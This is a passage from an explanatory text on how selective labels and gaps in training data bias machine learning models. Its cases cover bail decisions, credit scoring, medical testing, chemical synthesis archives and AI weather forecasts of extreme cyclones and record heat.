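A judge may also care about things the algorithm doesn't predict. If she jails someone who is likely to come to court but might hurt a witness, a comparison based on missed hearings will count her decision as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore looked at other outcomes. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities in who was jailed. This makes it less likely that the judges were simply pursuing a different goal, though no list of outcomes can include everything a judge might reasonably consider. The simulations also don't show what judges would do if they were given the algorithm's predictions.

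Later work supports the view that some judges make avoidable mistakes. The economist Ashesh Rambachan analysed 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City, as Courthouse News reports in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. He found that the decisions of at least 32% of judges were inconsistent with expected utility maximisation, the standard economic model in which people weigh the possible results of a choice by their probability. He also stressed that more accurate predictions would not necessarily lead to better decisions, because that depends on the justice system's goals.

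### Reject inference in credit scoring

Lenders faced the same problem long before machine learning researchers named it. Their term *reject inference* covers methods that assign likely outcomes to rejected applicants so that a credit-scoring model can learn from everyone who applied.

In one common version, an analyst sorts applicants into bands by credit score. Suppose one band contains 100 approved applicants, of whom 10 defaulted, and 100 rejected ones. The analyst could label 10 of the rejected applicants as defaulters, which assumes ignorability. Or she might suspect that the loan officers had good reasons for rejecting them and label 20 as defaulters instead. The lender then trains a new model on all 200 applicants.

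The approved loans fit either choice equally well. The new model can also easily look better tested than it is. If the lender holds out some of the 200 applicants at random, the analyst will have made up about half of the held-out outcomes, and the model will score well partly by reproducing her guess.

Evidence can sometimes replace the guess. A rejected applicant may have borrowed from another lender, and a credit bureau may have a record of whether she repaid. But that loan may have differed in size or interest rate, and applicants whom every lender rejected still have no outcome.

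*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using agreement among experts as an additional source of labels. If nearly every expert would reject a certain kind of case, the model can learn from such cases as though the expected bad outcome had occurred. This is sensible if the experts agree because they are right, but if they share a prejudice, the model will learn it as fact, and the rejected cases will have no recorded outcomes that could correct it.

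### Choosing which unscreened patients to test

Doctors can often still obtain the missing outcome by testing the patient. But the gap can be hard to notice if a database counts untested patients as healthy. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups have a disease. If doctors test a random 80% of one group and 40% of the other, and the test is perfect, the database will show rates of 8% and 4%. A model trained on it will learn that the second group is healthier.

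*A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (Mittal, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can become a vicious cycle. Diagnostic systems learn from patients whom doctors chose to screen, so they may never recognise types of patient whom doctors overlooked. As a first step, the researchers want to measure how well an existing model works on everyone, using as few new tests as possible.

The method starts with a probability distribution over the ways outcomes might depend on patients' recorded features. For each group of patients it might test next, the program simulates results from this distribution, updates the distribution as if those results were real, and calculates how uncertain the model's average error would still be. It learns to pick the group expected to leave the least uncertainty. Doctors then test those patients, the program updates the distribution with the real results,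 and the process repeats.

Which patients a hospital should test first depends on what it wants to learn, so the group with the most uncertain error rate is not always the best choice. Suppose young adults make up 40% of all patients, and the model's error rate for them is uncertain by 5 percentage points. Patients with a rare condition make up 2%, and the error rate for them is uncertain by 20 points. The young adults contribute $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ points of uncertainty to the overall error rate, and the patients with the rare condition contribute $0.02 \times 20 = 0.4$ points. Testing young adults first therefore makes sense for estimating the overall error rate, but a hospital that wanted to know whether the model was safe for patients with the rare condition should test those patients first.

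In a synthetic test, Mittal and colleagues divided a population into 51 clusters and gave the program starting labels from only one of them. It could then request 50 more labels in ten batches of five, an average of one for each remaining cluster. Planning one batch ahead gave better estimates of the model's error than choosing the cases with the most uncertain outcomes. This method also did well on intensive-care records from the eICU database, in which the researchers simulated selection bias.

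The eICU test differed from a real screening programme in several ways. The database already recorded whether each patient had died in hospital, so the researchers did not need to test anyone. They replaced these outcomes with risk scores from another model, and the "model" whose error they measured always predicted zero. They argue that this makes the problem no easier, because the difficulty comes from uncertainty about outcomes. They also found it hard to keep the program's estimates accurate as more data came in.

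The method assumes that the same features predict the same outcomes in screened and unscreened patients. If doctors screened people who looked ill, the starting labels will make unscreened patients with the same records seem sicker than they are. Testing unscreened patients can correct this by revealing their actual outcomes, but the program may be slow to request those tests if it already assigns a high probability to the wrong answer.

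### The cost of finding out

Random selection avoids this difficulty. Suppose the lender from the first example approves 40 of its 400 rejected applicants at random, and 12 of them default. The default rate among rejected applicants is then about 30%, and the rate for all 1,000 applicants is about 15%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 5.5 percentage points either way. Just 40 loans have narrowed the range for the overall rate from 40 points to about 11, and the lender didn't have to assume anything about what its loan officers knew. If the officers instead pick the 40 most promising applicants, their unrecorded information affects the data again.

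If each repaid loan earns \$200 and each default costs \$1,000, these 40 loans lose \$6,400. The lender can afford the experiment because it earns \$84,000 on the 600 loans it approved in the normal way. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how the lender can use what it learns. It makes money on any group that defaults less than one time in six. Some of the rejected applicants may belong to such a group, but 40 loans are probably too few to identify it.

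A lender that will see many more applicants has a reason to accept some losses early on. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, works out the best policy for a decision maker who learns outcomes only from the cases it accepts. In the simplest version, which ignores differences between applicants, the policy is to accept as long as the estimated chance of success is above a threshold. The threshold starts low, because early outcomes can inform many later decisions, and rises as labels accumulate. As with the hot stove effect, how much risk to take now depends on how often the decision maker can use what it learns.

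Loans made to gather data can harm borrowers as well as lenders, since a default can damage someone's credit for years. A medical test may involve radiation, a biopsy or a false alarm. If a court released people at random from among those it would normally jail, someone it released could harm a stranger who never agreed to take part. Using existing differences in leniency between judges is much easier to defend, although these differences give no information about defendants whom every judge would jail.

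Sometimes no acceptable experiment could reveal the missing outcomes. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect a patient with a severe brain injury not to recover, nobody will ever know whether she would have. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines outcome prediction for neurological patients and argues that reweighting and imputation are difficult to justify there. Whether an outcome is observed depends on the same kind of judgement that the model is supposed to support, and perhaps on things that doctors noticed at the bedside but did not record. The study fills in the missing labels with experts' opinions about what would have happened, but if doctors in general are too pessimistic about some type of patient, the experts may be too.

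## A chemistry archive shaped by what chemists chose to try

Chemists rarely face that obstacle. If nobody knows whether two substances react in acid, someone can mix them in acid and find out, often with a day's work. Their archives still have large gaps because chemists tend to reuse recipes that have worked before.

In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) measured this habit in their own field and then ran some of the reactions that chemists had left out. They study amine-templated metal oxides, crystals in which metal and oxygen form a framework around organic molecules called amines. A chemist heats the ingredients with water in a sealed vessel and hopes for a crystal large enough for its structure to be determined with X-rays. According to the team's own account, *Confessions of an Irrational Chemist*,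 the study began when they were building machine learning models and noticed that their training data clustered around certain recipes.

### A few popular amines

Publishers require chemists to deposit new crystal structures in the Cambridge Structural Database. It contained 5,010 structures of this kind, made with 415 different amines. The 70 most common amines (17%) accounted for 79% of the structures. That is an average of 56 structures for each of these amines and 3 for each of the others.

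A distribution this uneven can arise if each success with an amine makes chemists more likely to choose it again, much as each logged crime in the urn model makes the officer more likely to return. But chemists might also favor the popular amines because they are cheaper, easier to buy or better at forming crystals. Jia and colleagues tried to rule out these other explanations.

They picked 55 amines sold by major suppliers, of which 27 were popular, 16 were unpopular and 12 were not in the database. Prices did not differ significantly between the groups. To test reactivity, the team planned ten reactions for each amine, all producing compounds of vanadium and boron, and chose the acidity (pH) and the amount of amine at random. They ran 548 reactions. The students who carried out and scored the reactions did not know which amines were popular.

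At least one reaction gave good crystals for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%). The popular amines did slightly worse, though the difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.26$). With so few amines, the popular ones might still have a real advantage of up to about 12 percentage points, but that would hardly explain why each has 18 times as many published structures.

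The experiment shows that chemists neglected amines they could easily have used, but not that habit explains all of the unevenness. Some of the other rare amines in the database may be expensive or awkward to handle, and the 5,010 structures are not all vanadium borates. Jia and colleagues also considered whether chemists preferred certain amines because the products were more useful, but they dismissed this by argument, without testing it.

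### Recipes at pH 8

The database doesn't include failed attempts, so the team used their own laboratory notebooks to study the choice of reaction conditions. Over three years, three students had run 557 vanadium borate reactions, nearly all at pH 8, the value in an earlier published recipe.

The random recipes could have any whole-number pH from 1 to 8, and most were towards the upper end. The distribution the team used gives pH 8 only about one time in five. Reactions succeeded more often at higher pH, but they succeeded over a wide range.

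The notebooks could not show this, because pH hardly varied in them. When the researchers used a statistical test to select the most informative features for prediction, pH was in the top five for the random data but outside the top 20 for the notebook data.

Chemists often change one variable at a time to tell what caused a difference. Joshua Schrier and Alex Norquist, two members of the team, argue in *After the Paper* that this method stops working when a recipe has ten or fifteen variables. With ten variables and five possible values for each, changing one at a time from a standard recipe takes 41 experiments. There are nearly 10 million possible recipes, and none of the 41 tested changes two variables together.

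### Training on notebooks and on random recipes

Jia and colleagues then compared models trained on the two kinds of data. They used only reactions with the 37 amines that occurred in both sets, which left 467 reactions from the notebooks and 370 random ones. Both sets included failures. They tested the models on 110 new reactions, with ten random recipes for each of 11 amines that neither model had seen.

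| | Notebook model | Random-data model |
|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 467 | 370 |
| Correct predictions | 69% | 79% |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Successes found, out of 41 | 19 (46%) | 35 (85%) |

The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Since 69 of the 110 reactions failed, a model that always predicted failure would have been right 63% of the time, and the notebook model did only a little better. The random-data model correctly predicted 16 more successes than the notebook model, but it also wrongly predicted success five more times.

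These figures come from the best of seven model types for each training set, which the researchers chose by performance on the test reactions themselves. Both models predict the outcome of a new reaction from the most similar reactions in the training data, two for the notebook model and five for the random-data model.

| Type of model | Accuracy, notebook data | Accuracy, random data |
|---|---|---|
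| Nearest neighbours (2) | 69% | 71% |
| Nearest neighbours (5) | 51% | 79% |
| Logistic regression | 44% | 59% |
| Random forest | 51% | 61% |
| Naive Bayes | 63% | 57% |
| Linear support vector machine | 53% | 49% |
| Decision tree | 50% | 47% |

The random data gave better accuracy for four types of model and the notebook data for three. With two neighbours, the results were almost equal, and both models found 19 of the 41 successes. Only three of the 14 models did better than always predicting failure. The random data were probably more informative, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of model.

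The test also favoured the random data, because the researchers generated the test recipes by the same kind of random procedure. Apart from the new amines, the test conditions were similar to those in the random-data model's training set, whereas the notebook model had to extrapolate from pH 8 to a much wider range. Jia and colleagues found that the random training reactions were, on average, closer to the test reactions, and gave this as a reason for the better predictions.

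The random data therefore covered this target distribution better. The notebooks might well be the better guide for a chemist who intended to keep working at pH 8, but the study didn't test that case. For chemists looking for new compounds, the wider range seems the more relevant target.

### Reactions on which the models disagreed

The team also compared the models in the laboratory. They generated 10,000 random recipes for each of the 11 test amines, and the two models made the same prediction for 81% of the recipes. For three amines, the models agreed on every recipe. For each of the other eight, the researchers ran reactions that one model predicted would succeed and the other predicted would fail, taking ten of each model's most confident predictions of success. The random-data model made such predictions for all eight amines and the notebook model for only two, which gave 100 reactions.

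| Amine | Successes, random-data model's picks | Successes, notebook model's picks |
|---|---|---|
| N,N,N′,N′-tetramethyl-1,3-diaminobutane | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 1,4-dimethylpiperazine | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Six other amines | 26 of 60 | no picks |
| Total | 38 of 80 | 16 of 20 |

On the two amines for which both models had picks, the notebook model did better, with 16 successes against 12, although the whole difference comes from one amine. It was also right more often across all 100 reactions, correctly predicting 16 successes and 42 failures, 58 in total. Because the models disagreed on every reaction, the random-data model was right on the other 42.

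A chemist looking for new compounds may still prefer the random-data model. A failed reaction takes up about a day, but if she skips one that would have worked, she may never find the compound. The notebook model predicted that all 60 reactions with the other six amines would fail, yet 26 succeeded, including at least one for each amine. In the 110-reaction test, seven amines had at least one success. The notebook model correctly predicted none of the successes for two of them, while the random-data model correctly predicted at least one for each of the seven.

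So the notebook model was too pessimistic about unfamiliar recipes, but when it predicted a success it was usually right. This result is narrower than the headline comparison suggests. In *After the Paper*, Schrier and Norquist present random selection as better than relying on people, but they don't claim that it is the best way to design experiments.

Jia and colleagues recommend that chemists list their options, rule out those that are impossible, unsafe or too expensive, and choose at random from the rest. Choosing experiments at random is much easier to justify than releasing defendants at random, because a failed crystallization harms hardly anyone. But the data will still lack any options left off the list. The team's random recipes varied only the pH and the amount of amine, and kept the temperature at 90 °C and the heating time at 24 hours, so a model trained on them has no data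 on what happens at 150 °C.

### Unpublished failures and untried reactions

A reaction can be missing from the literature because it failed and nobody published the result, or because nobody ran it. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Boser, Spies and Glorius, 2026) calls the first *reporting bias* and the second *selection bias*. The comparison between notebooks and random recipes concerns selection bias, because the notebooks included the failures.

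Suppose chemists have run 100 reactions at pH 8 and none at pH 4. Of the 100 reactions, 40 worked, and only the successes were published, so the literature shows 40 successes from an unknown number of attempts. If everyone published their notebooks, a model could learn that 40% of reactions work at pH 8, but it would still have no data for pH 4.

Boser and colleagues try to correct reporting bias without access to the notebooks. Their program starts with the published successes and a large set of unlabelled reactions, some of which would work. It hides a few known successes among the unlabelled reactions as "spies" and trains a classifier to separate the remaining successes from everything else. The spies' scores show how the classifier rates successes that aren't labelled as successes. If an unlabelled reaction scores lower than almost all the spies, the program adds it to the training data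 as a probable failure.

To test this, the researchers took data sets with known outcomes and hid the failures. One set contained 3,955 Buchwald–Hartwig couplings, reactions that drug chemists often use to attach an amine to a ring of carbon atoms. A model trained only on the successes mispredicted the yield, the percentage of the possible product that a reaction gives, by 11.1 points on average. Adding the probable failures reduced the error to 6.8 points. A model trained on the full data, including the real failures, had an error of 4.0 points. Across four data sets, the method removed between 33% and 75% of the extra error caused by hiding the failures.

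The method assumes that every successful reaction has the same chance $c$ of appearing in the literature. If $x$ describes a reaction, then

$$P(\text{published} \mid x) = c \cdot P(\text{works} \mid x),$$

so the kinds of reaction that chemists seldom publish are the kinds that seldom work. Selection bias breaks this assumption. If nobody tries pH 4, then $c$ is zero there, and a reaction that always works at pH 4 is as absent from the literature as one that never does. The program would probably label such reactions as failures, and a model trained on the result would treat the chemists' neglect as evidence.

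Boser and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation covers only reporting bias, but they suggest that the method still suits chemistry because reactions between randomly chosen substances hardly ever work. Random recipes succeeded more often in the earlier study (41 of 110), but those were variations on a recipe that chemists already knew to work. Treating unpublished reactions as failures is therefore probably safer far from known chemistry than close to it, where Jia and colleagues found successes that the notebook model had missed.

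### Models that learn chemists' habits

A model can also score well by predicting what chemists do instead of what works best. *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights* (Sun and David, 2024) examines 31,782 recipes that a team including Sun had extracted from scientific papers by computer. Of the 237 recipes for one family of superconductors, 80% use barium carbonate as the barium source. The mixture usually has to be baked for many hours, ground up and baked again. Sun and his collaborators produced the superconductor in 25 minutes using barium peroxide.

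Chemists have a reason to avoid barium peroxide, because it slowly turns into carbonate in air, which makes it hard to measure out accurately. Sun and David still think the faster recipe is worth the trouble, and see the preference for carbonate as a sign that chemists rely on earlier recipes.

One program trained on the extracted recipes suggests starting materials for a new compound. When allowed up to five suggestions, it matched the published choice 82% of the time. But barium peroxide would usually count as a wrong answer on such a test, even though it would make the reaction much faster. Predicted heating times also reflect chemists' habits, since chemists often leave a furnace on overnight for their own convenience. Testing on held-out recipes can't reveal this problem, because the chemists who wrote them had the same habits.

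Sun and David learned more from the archive's unusual entries. A few chemists had first combined two of their ingredients into an unusual intermediate, then added the rest. Calculations of the energy released suggested why this worked. Powders react two at a time, and if the first pair releases most of the energy, too little is left to complete the reaction. A robotic laboratory tested the idea on 35 known compounds, and the unusual intermediates often gave better results than the standard ingredients. Some of the intermediates were not in the archive, so a model trained on it would have been very unlikely to predict them, and finding them took physical theory and new experiments.

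### A company archive of difficult reactions

In high-throughput experimentation, chemists run many tiny reactions in parallel, often with robots, and record the failures as well as the successes. Ahlbrecht, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?*, published 66,000 such reactions from the drug company Roche. They ranked catalysts and other ingredients by how far each one's best results exceeded the average for the same starting materials. For Buchwald–Hartwig couplings, their top recommendations hardly overlapped with those that some of the same researchers had earlier drawn from the literature.

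But this archive has a bias of its own, which Ahlbrecht and colleagues call survivorship bias. Most of the reactions reached the laboratory only after a chemist elsewhere in the company had tried them and failed. Suppose a standard catalyst works for 80 reactions out of 100, and a newer one works for half of all reactions, whether or not the standard one does. Chemists try the standard catalyst first and send the 20 failures to the laboratory. The standard catalyst works for none of those 20, and the newer one works for about ten. The newer catalyst therefore looks better in the laboratory's records. It is the right choice for reactions that reach the laboratory, but the standard one is still the better first choice for a new reaction.

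Published data are usually skewed the other way. *Yield Smarter, Not Harder* observes that yields from papers and patents tend to be high, while those from high-throughput experiments are lower, partly because measuring out tiny volumes introduces errors.

The Roche data also leave out some failures. Ahlbrecht and colleagues included a plate (a tray of parallel reactions) only if at least one reaction produced more than a small amount of the desired product. Cost influenced which ingredients people put on the plates, and long projects contributed many similar molecules. The researchers tested a plate based on their recommendations against plates designed from the literature and by a machine learning model, using two difficult couplings. Their plate was the only one to give any product in the first coupling, and no plate worked in the second. Two reactions are too few to say much about the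 method.

### Do automated laboratories remove the bias?

People still design most of these plates. In a *self-driving laboratory*, a program also chooses the next experiment, using the results so far. *Tech-Enhanced Synthesis* lists reduced human bias among the advantages. This is partly right, because a program defaults to pH 8 only if someone sets that default. However, people still make choices that determine what such a laboratory records.

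*Automated navigation of condensate phase behavior with active machine learning* describes a system in which an algorithm selects the experiments, but people define the initial search space. Nothing outside that space will enter the archive, however long the robots run.

People may also give the program knowledge from old recipes. According to *Sustainable Materials Design With Multi‐Modal Artificial Intelligence*, the robotic A-Lab made 36 of 57 target materials in 17 days and planned its work partly with rules of thumb learned from published recipes. Those rules may carry over chemists' habits, but the A-Lab could depart from them because it also used calculated energies and learned from its own results.

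The program's goal also affects which recipes it tries. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists searching efficiently, optimising some quantity, and learning to predict outcomes as typical aims. A program that only seeks the highest yield is prone to the hot stove effect, so its archive will have the most data on recipes close to the best one it has found. To predict outcomes everywhere, a program should also try recipes whose results are uncertain, including many that will probably fail.

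Schrier and Norquist have since turned to robots themselves, and *After the Paper* asks what would happen if chemists could run all the reactions. That is still a long way off. One of the data sets that Boser and colleagues used contains 11,328 reactions, about 0.1% of the 11.5 million that its creators had considered. They chose the reactions to be as varied as possible, and fewer than 29% gave a yield above 20%, a much lower share than in data sets built around promising conditions.

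## Weather models trained without the strongest cyclones

Weather archives don't depend on anyone's choice of what to try, but they contain few of the most violent storms because such storms are rare. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) widened this gap on purpose by deleting strong cyclones from a model's training data. (A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to occur in the training data.) No policy created this gap, so the study doesn't show how decision makers distort their own records. It is a clean test of whether validation loss can miss a gap in the data, because the researchers knew exactly what was missing and had real storms to test the model on.

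### Five training sets

FourCastNet is a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. Each prediction becomes the next input, so the network can forecast several days ahead. It is trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

The air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone falls as the storm strengthens, so Sun and colleagues classified storms by their lowest pressure in ERA5. A storm below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Category 3 or higher on the standard five-point scale. They counted a storm as Category 5 if it stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They then prepared five versions of the data for 1979–2015.

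| Version | Samples removed | Strong tropical cyclones left |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | All |
| Random cut | 25%, chosen at random from samples without strong cyclones | All |
| No strong cyclones | 25%, all those with tropical pressure below 988 hPa and the 12 hours before | None |
| None in the Western Pacific | About 13% | Those in other oceans |
| None in the North Atlantic | About 2% | Those in other oceans |

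Each sample is a snapshot of the whole globe, so deleting a cyclone near Japan also deletes that day's weather in France. A model trained on the third version might do worse just because it had less data, or less data from the cyclone season. The random cut tests this by removing the same number of samples, with the same seasonal pattern, while keeping every strong cyclone.

The researchers trained five models on each version, each starting from different random values. Each of the 25 models took about a week to train on four graphics processors, so the researchers studied only one kind of network and one kind of extreme weather.

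### Ordinary scores and Category 5 forecasts

By standard measures, the models trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate, both globally and in the tropics, as the models trained on the full archive or a randomly cut one. They also did about as well on Category 1 and 2 storms and on the paths of the strongest storms. These tests used weather from after the training period, whereas held-out samples from the reduced archive would have contained no strong tropical cyclones.

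Sun and colleagues found the difference when they looked at the intensity of 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. They ran each version's five models from 51 slightly different starting conditions, giving 255 forecasts per storm for each version. One set of forecasts began a day before the storm's pressure fell to 988 hPa, and another a day after.

The full and random-cut models followed the storms fairly well but tended to make them too weak. The models trained without strong cyclones did reasonably well for the first day if the storm was still weak at the start. But once the real storm's pressure approached 988 hPa, the forecast storms almost stopped strengthening, and their pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If the storm was already strong at the start, these models forecast that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and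 was about to break down.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 kilometres an hour within a day. Almost all the forecasts from the full and random-cut models predicted that its pressure would fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late. All 255 forecasts from the models trained without strong cyclones had the storm weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for the full five days.

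Forecasters often treat disagreement between forecasts as a sign of uncertainty, but these forecasts all agreed on whether Lee would become a Category 5 storm. Training the network five times didn't help, because all five copies had the same gap in their training data. A forecaster could not have told from the output that these forecasts were worse than the same models' good forecasts of ordinary storms.

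Since the random-cut models did well, neither the smaller amount of data nor its seasonal distribution can explain the failure. Deleting the snapshots might also have removed other weather that often accompanies strong cyclones, but this probably doesn't explain the failure, because the models that failed still performed normally on everyday weather and weaker storms.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the models differed in how well they obeyed a physical law. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds around a cyclone approximately satisfy *gradient-wind balance*:

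$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V_g^2}{r} + fV_g.$$

Here $r$ is the distance from the storm's centre, $V_g$ the wind speed around it, $Z$ the height of a surface of equal pressure, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, and $f$ a measure of the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward push from the circular motion and the Earth's rotation. ERA5 storms satisfied this equation, but forecasts from both the full models and those trained without strong cyclones did not satisfy it within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The full models were much better at forecasting Category 5 storms even though they were no more consistent with the equation, so forcing a network to obey it might not make up for the missing examples.

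### Strong storms from another ocean

Models trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean basin did much better in that basin than models trained without strong cyclones from anywhere. They forecast that every tested storm there would strengthen, whether it started weak or strong, and many of the forecast storms had pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the models trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones did about as well as those trained on the full data.

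This is substantial evidence that a model can fill a gap in one place with what it learned elsewhere. The result surprised Sun and colleagues because the inputs implicitly include location, so a network could have learned that strong cyclones occur only in certain oceans. The transfer was incomplete on average, perhaps because these models had fewer strong cyclones to learn from. The Western Pacific test is more demanding because about half of the deleted samples came from there, whereas the models without North Atlantic examples still had roughly nine tenths of the strong-cyclone samples.

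The training data contained no strong Western Pacific cyclones, so their density ratio with respect to location was infinite. But tropical cyclones in the Western Pacific and North Atlantic both draw their energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses in rising air, and their winds and pressures have similar distributions. Strong cyclones in the two basins therefore belong largely to the same regime. The training data covered these shared features, which was enough for useful forecasts.

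### Deep lows outside the tropics

The archive without strong cyclones still contained many storms with pressure below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics were removed only when they coincided with a strong tropical cyclone. A histogram of global pressure would have shown no gap, but these remaining storms did not help the network forecast Category 5 cyclones.

Sun and colleagues attribute this to the different physics of tropical cyclones and storms outside the tropics. Storms outside the tropics get their energy mainly from temperature contrasts between air masses, and their winds are distributed differently. Wind speed rises markedly in the tropics as pressure falls below 1,000 hPa, but the relation is much looser in the middle latitudes, where very low pressure quite often occurs with light winds. The network receives 20 variables at every point on the globe, so its inputs differ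 between the two kinds of storm even when their lowest pressure is the same.

| Storms missing from training | What a check would show | Result on Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cyclones in one basin | No examples in that basin | Partial success |
| Strong cyclones everywhere in the tropics | Plenty of equally low pressures worldwide | Failure |

So checking one variable can mislead in either direction. Checking only location would make the first gap look worse than it was, and checking only pressure would hide the second. It is better to check whether the archive contains storms in which the variables are related in the same way, which is how a regime was defined at the start. This is harder, because someone must know enough about storms to decide which relations matter.

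### Twice the local record in Dubai

*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 with the data used to train two other weather models, GraphCast and FuXi. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide around the city peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours. The highest value there in the training data was 33 millimetres.

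GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 millimetres five days ahead and about 41 millimetres eight days ahead. FuXi got the timing and location about right five days ahead, but forecast a peak of only around 25 millimetres.

GraphCast's training data included many storms of the same type as Dubai's elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, with as much rain or more, up to 126 millimetres in 12 hours. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest that GraphCast succeeded through *translocation*, in which a model learns from strong events in one region and applies this to another, rather than by extrapolating from weaker rain in Dubai. FourCastNet had done the same across oceans. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, also warns that a local record may not be unprecedented in a global training set.

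The evidence for translocation is weaker here than in the cyclone experiment. A direct test would be to retrain GraphCast without the similar storms in other regions, but the researchers considered this too expensive. Instead, they measured how small changes in the input at each point on the globe affected the forecast for Dubai six hours later, and found that even distant points had some influence. This shows that the network uses information from distant places to make a forecast, but not that it learned about heavy rain from distant storms.

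Sun and colleagues also looked at five of the heaviest rainfalls from similar storms in the Northern Hemisphere between 2020 and 2023. All exceeded 90 millimetres in 12 hours, but five days ahead GraphCast forecast peaks of only 30 to 60 millimetres. The training data contained even heavier rain, so a gap in that data can't fully explain the low forecasts.

Part of the reason is that these networks blur small, intense features. If a model puts a burst of rain 50 kilometres from where it falls, it is penalized twice, for the rain it wrongly forecast and for the rain it missed. Forecasting moderate rain over a wider area is safer. FuXi's forecast for Dubai improved from about 25 millimetres five days ahead to about 44 millimetres one day ahead, with the same training data. An underestimated extreme therefore doesn't by itself show that the archive lacks similar events.

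### Record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on far more events. They compared them with HRES, the physics-based high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). For each calendar month at every point on a global land grid, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017 as the records. In 2020, the weather broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind.

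The AI models generally did better than HRES across all weather, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models have a systematic problem with extrapolation.

This result depends partly on how forecasts are scored. Suppose the record is 38 °C and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 34 °C or 40 °C. A model that minimises its average squared error will forecast 37 °C, and its squared error will be 9 either way. A model that always forecasts 40 °C has a squared error of 0 on hot days and 36 on the others, or 18 on average, so the first model is better overall. But if we count only the days that broke the record, the second model is better because it has no error, while the first model's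 forecast is always below the record.

Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. They also compared forecasts on occasions when both GraphCast and HRES predicted a record, and HRES still did better. Later analyses differ on what this means. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that HRES does better when a test includes only extremes that happened, that AI models usually do better when false alarms count more than misses, and that the forecasts contain similar amounts of information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) finds that, after correcting for systematic errors in each model's forecasts, GraphCast and FuXi are the most informative in most settings, even at record levels.

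Newer AI models avoid the problem in the example by giving a range of possible outcomes, so they can forecast an even chance of 40 °C. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models forecast heat records better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions) in every region and at every lead time tested. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports similar results for most of the variables it examined. Together, these studies are good evidence that AI models do not generally fail once the weather passes a local record.

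But they don't contradict the cyclone experiment. A temperature that breaks the May record in Oslo may be normal there in July, or in Madrid in May, so the training data may include many similar days. The cyclone researchers removed every strong tropical cyclone in the world from the training data. A comparable test for heat would remove all intense heat waves of a given type, wherever they occurred. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that networks may be able to learn some other kinds of extremes from weaker examples.

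### Newer models on 178 cyclones

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models that produce ensembles, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The comparison covers 178 cyclones of at least Category 1, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025.

The AI models often forecast a storm's path better than the physics-based ensemble did. FGN gave a higher probability to the actual positions for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that the researchers could score. For the earlier storms, GenCast did better in 68% of cases and FourCastNet 3 in 58%. A cyclone's path depends largely on winds over a wide area, and these winds are not rare, so a model can forecast the path well without many examples of extreme storms.

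GenCast and FGN still underestimated peak winds in the 2025 storms at short and medium lead times, whereas the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. The global average again hid some of the differences between models. GenCast scored only about 1% better than FourCastNet 3 over the whole globe, but 3–5% better around cyclones for most of the forecast.

The three models' training data included strong cyclones, so these results don't show how the models would perform without them. But the ERA5 archive underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, partly because its grid is coarse, so it may have recorded these storms as weaker than they were. GenCast and FGN were trained further on ECMWF analyses with stronger winds, yet the storms they forecast were still closer in strength to those in ERA5. This suggests that the earlier training on ERA5 still influenced them, although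 Chalumeau and colleagues did not isolate its effect.

The models did reproduce the relation between wind and pressure. The rank correlation between the two across forecast storms was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the ECMWF analyses. A model can learn that lower pressure goes with stronger wind and still forecast values that are too moderate for both.

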